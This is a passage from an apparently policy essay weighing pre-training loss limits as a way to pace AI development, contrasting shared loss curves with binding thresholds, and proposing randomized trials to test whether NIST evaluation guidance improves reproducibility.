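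An auditor would probably catch such a crude trick. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use an even cruder example, a model that never writes the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one. They worry more about cases in which nobody can tell whether a developer is cheating. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, which could both improve the model and change the loss.

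The last drawback Kaplan lists is that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. If so, the limit could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Kaplan prefers to measure several things together: general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to cheat, but evasion and research speedup are harder to measure than loss, and laboratories would first have to agree on how to test them.

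### Sharing a measure is different from fixing a limit

Publishing loss figures and agreeing not to cross a loss threshold are separate decisions with very different risks. A developer that publishes its figures gives competitors some information, as Pachocki acknowledges, but otherwise loses little, and anyone can stop using the measure if it proves misleading. Developers can start publishing without a common scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that the two companies' curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because each company used its own data and units. A sudden change in slope is still informative. However, Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the change in OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

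The exchange gives some support to the view that sharing a measure helps expose its faults. OpenAI published its figures on November 22. Within 12 days, outsiders had calculated the change in slope and raised the problem of tokens, and a competitor had supplied data showing what the measure misses. Nobody involved had a legal duty or a safety threshold to defend.

A limit is a pass mark, and it needs much stronger evidence. Developers would have to know that models become too dangerous to build at about the chosen loss, or at least that staying above it makes disaster less likely. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 is therefore an educated guess about the loss at which the next large change will come.

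Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think that developers should adopt a limit now, under a reasonable third party. They accept that it would be incomplete and open to gaming, but they believe that slowing AI progress is urgent and that an imperfect standard could serve as a baseline for better ones. A limit doesn't have to measure danger accurately to be useful. Speed limits on roads, for example, prevent some deaths even though speed only roughly predicts who will crash.

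Their argument depends on how quickly the limit could change. If better reinforcement learning made a model dangerous at a loss of 0.75, developers would have to add a new limit within months. Companies that had built their plans around the old limit might resist, and governments might treat compliance with it as proof of safety. Larsen and colleagues also point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, which could produce a sudden jump in ability if the agreement collapsed. They would prefer a proposal that also limited this unused progress, and they consider a limit on loss alone weaker than other ways to slow development.

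For now, developers could share their models' loss on a common, hidden text, together with capability scores and a description of later training. Researchers could then find out where loss predicts dangerous abilities. Sharing this data would not slow anybody down, which is a serious objection for people who think the danger is months away. They might reasonably accept a crude temporary limit, but it should have an end date so that continuing it requires a new decision.

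### How to tell whether guidance has improved research

NIST's 2024 plan called for a better way to judge whether a topic is ready for a standard. Finding out afterwards whether the standard helped is a separate problem. AI 800-2, for example, is meant to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations. Transparency is the easiest of these to check, because a researcher can compare how many published results included their evaluation settings before and after the guidance. But a laboratory could report every setting without learning anything new about its models.

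Detecting a change in reproducibility takes more data. Suppose the guidance reduced the share of noticeably conflicting scores from the 51.9 percent that Reuel and colleagues found to about 42 percent. A researcher would need about 390 model-benchmark pairs with results from several organizations before the guidance, and another 390 after it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Only 1.8 percent of the pairs in their collection had such results, so at that rate the researcher would have to search nearly 22,000 pairs in each period or pay for new runs.

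An improvement might also have happened without the guidance, for example because more laboratories had started to use the same software. Careful laboratories are more likely to follow the guidance, so comparing them with laboratories that don't wouldn't show whether the guidance caused the improvement. NIST could instead invite 100 teams to apply for help using the guidance, choose 50 at random to get it first, and have an independent group try to reproduce results from all 100 a year later. The teams that waited would show what happens without the help.

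That experiment could show whether guidance makes results more reproducible, but it would not detect lock-in, which affects a whole field at once. To detect lock-in, researchers would have to record when someone first publicly reported a serious fault in a widely used test and how long others kept relying on the test afterward. They could then compare tests endorsed by an official body with similar tests that had no endorsement. With only a few endorsed tests to study, and several years needed to follow each, they could detect only a very large difference.
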